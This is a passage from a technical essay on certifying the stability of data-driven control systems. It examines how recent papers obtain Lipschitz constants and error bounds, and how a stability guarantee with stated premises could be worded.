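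*On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) tests stability directly from data points and plots its estimated Lipschitz constants against the true ones. For a controlled oscillator, one of the true constants is the same everywhere, but its estimate is wrong in some regions. This comparison, too, is possible only because the plant is simulated.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers still need a constant from outside the data. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability*, the source of the unicycle benchmark, treats its systems as black boxes but derives their Lipschitz constants from known Jacobians. It also calculates separate constants for small regions, which makes the test less conservative. For a vehicle steering controller, it gives the formula

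L = √((1 + l⁻²)(v² + k²)),

where l is the wheelbase, v the speed and k a parameter of the model. A formula like this is much easier to audit than a bare number, because an engineer can insert the longest and shortest wheelbase and the highest speed.

*Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction via an LP-based selection* (2026) estimates the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system returns to equilibrium. For a version of the Van der Pol oscillator, the method certifies 45.53 per cent of the true region. The certificate relies on stated Lipschitz constants of 2.15 and 6.35 for the two outputs, on a square with sides of length 1. Both values are valid and somewhat larger than they need to be. The first output is −2x₂, which has a constant of exactly 2. The gradient of the second has a length of at most about 5.04, and its constant is still only 5.65 if distance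 is measured as the larger of the two coordinate differences.

Neural ODE papers often bound the trajectory error instead. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) starts both the plant and the model at the same state and integrates the difference between their vector fields. If that difference never exceeds ε, Grönwall's inequality limits the distance between the trajectories after time t to

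(ε/L_g)(e^(L_g·t) − 1).

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses the same kind of argument and notes that the true vector field is "unknown in most scenarios". The final formula does not contain L_f, but it still depends on an assumption about the plant's smoothness through ε. An engineer who calculates ε as e + (L_f + L_g)h has to supply L_f. Training the network to have a smaller L_g slows the growth of the error but gives no information about L_f.

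The formula's error bound also quickly becomes too large to be useful. For the Van der Pol model of Wei and colleagues, ε is 0.90 and L_g is 4.02, so the error bound after one second is about 12, although the domain is a square with sides of length 5.

The kernel-based controller of Jang and colleagues (2026) learns an inverse model c, which gives the input that produces a desired next output. At each step, the controller aims for an output already in its data. Its guarantee depends on a function γ(d). If the current state is within d of a recorded state, the next state is within γ(d) of the recorded next state. Calculating γ requires Lipschitz constants L_f for the plant and L_c for the inverse model, as well as a bound B on the inverse model's RKHS norm.

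In Jang and colleagues' first example, L_f = 6.5, L_c = 0.22 and B = 1. The norm bound B is exact because they built the plant so that its inverse model is a single kernel function. The example therefore tests the rest of the method, but not whether an engineer could find B.

The printed formula for the interpolation error contains √(1 − k), where k is the kernel value at distance d, but a bound from the nearest sample requires √(1 − k²). With the correction, γ(d) for small d is approximately

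(1 + L_f)(1 + L_c + 0.354B)·d,

or 11.8d, about 7 per cent more than the printed formula gives. This expression also shows which constant matters most. Doubling L_f raises γ by 87 per cent, doubling B raises it by 22 per cent and doubling L_c by 14 per cent. An engineer with limited time should therefore work on L_f first, even though B is harder to justify.

The guarantee also requires balls around the recorded states to cover the whole target region, so that the controller can keep the state there. If the goal is to hold the output within δ of zero, the balls have a radius of at most δ/9.15, even by the uncorrected formula. The recorded outputs are a third apart, so for any δ below 1 the balls are too small to cover the region. For δ of 1 or more, the guarantee adds nothing, because the example's constraints already keep the output between −1 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain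 why the simulated outputs settle near zero.

The second example is an inverted pendulum with a time step of one millisecond. Jang and colleagues set γ(d) = 1.005d instead of using their formula, which would give a far larger value because L_c is at least 90,000 in their units. No valid γ can be as small as the one they chose, since by their equation for the plant, the next output alone can change by 2.23 times the change in the state. They also replace the interpolant with an approximate Gaussian process that does not pass through the samples, which the error bound does not cover. The simulation shows that the controller can work well, but it does not test the guarantee.

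### Wording a guarantee

A guarantee should state its premises in the same paragraph as its number, with the source of each constant and the tolerance. For the one-metre pendulum, it could read:

> For all angles from −π to π and velocities from −2 to 2 radians per second, the model's acceleration is within 1.41 radians per second squared of the real pendulum's if the real acceleration has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on this domain. Distances are Euclidean, with angles in radians and velocities in radians per second. The limit of 10 follows from a rod length of 1 metre, a friction coefficient of at most 0.5 and drawings that show no stops or detents. The 2,624 exact samples are consistent with this limit but cannot confirm it. The model fits every sample exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, computed with LipSDP-Neuron. The samples' fill distance is 0.0706. The stability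 proof holds as long as the real acceleration's Lipschitz constant is below 18.3 and the pendulum stays in this domain.

If the constant is an estimate, the sentence about the rod and the drawings has to change. For the quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues, it could read:

The constant of 0.216 is a statistical estimate. It is large enough with a probability of 97.5 per cent if the samples are independent and the largest slopes in each batch already follow their limiting distribution. The observed slopes passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the second condition (p = 0.43), but this does not prove that the condition holds.
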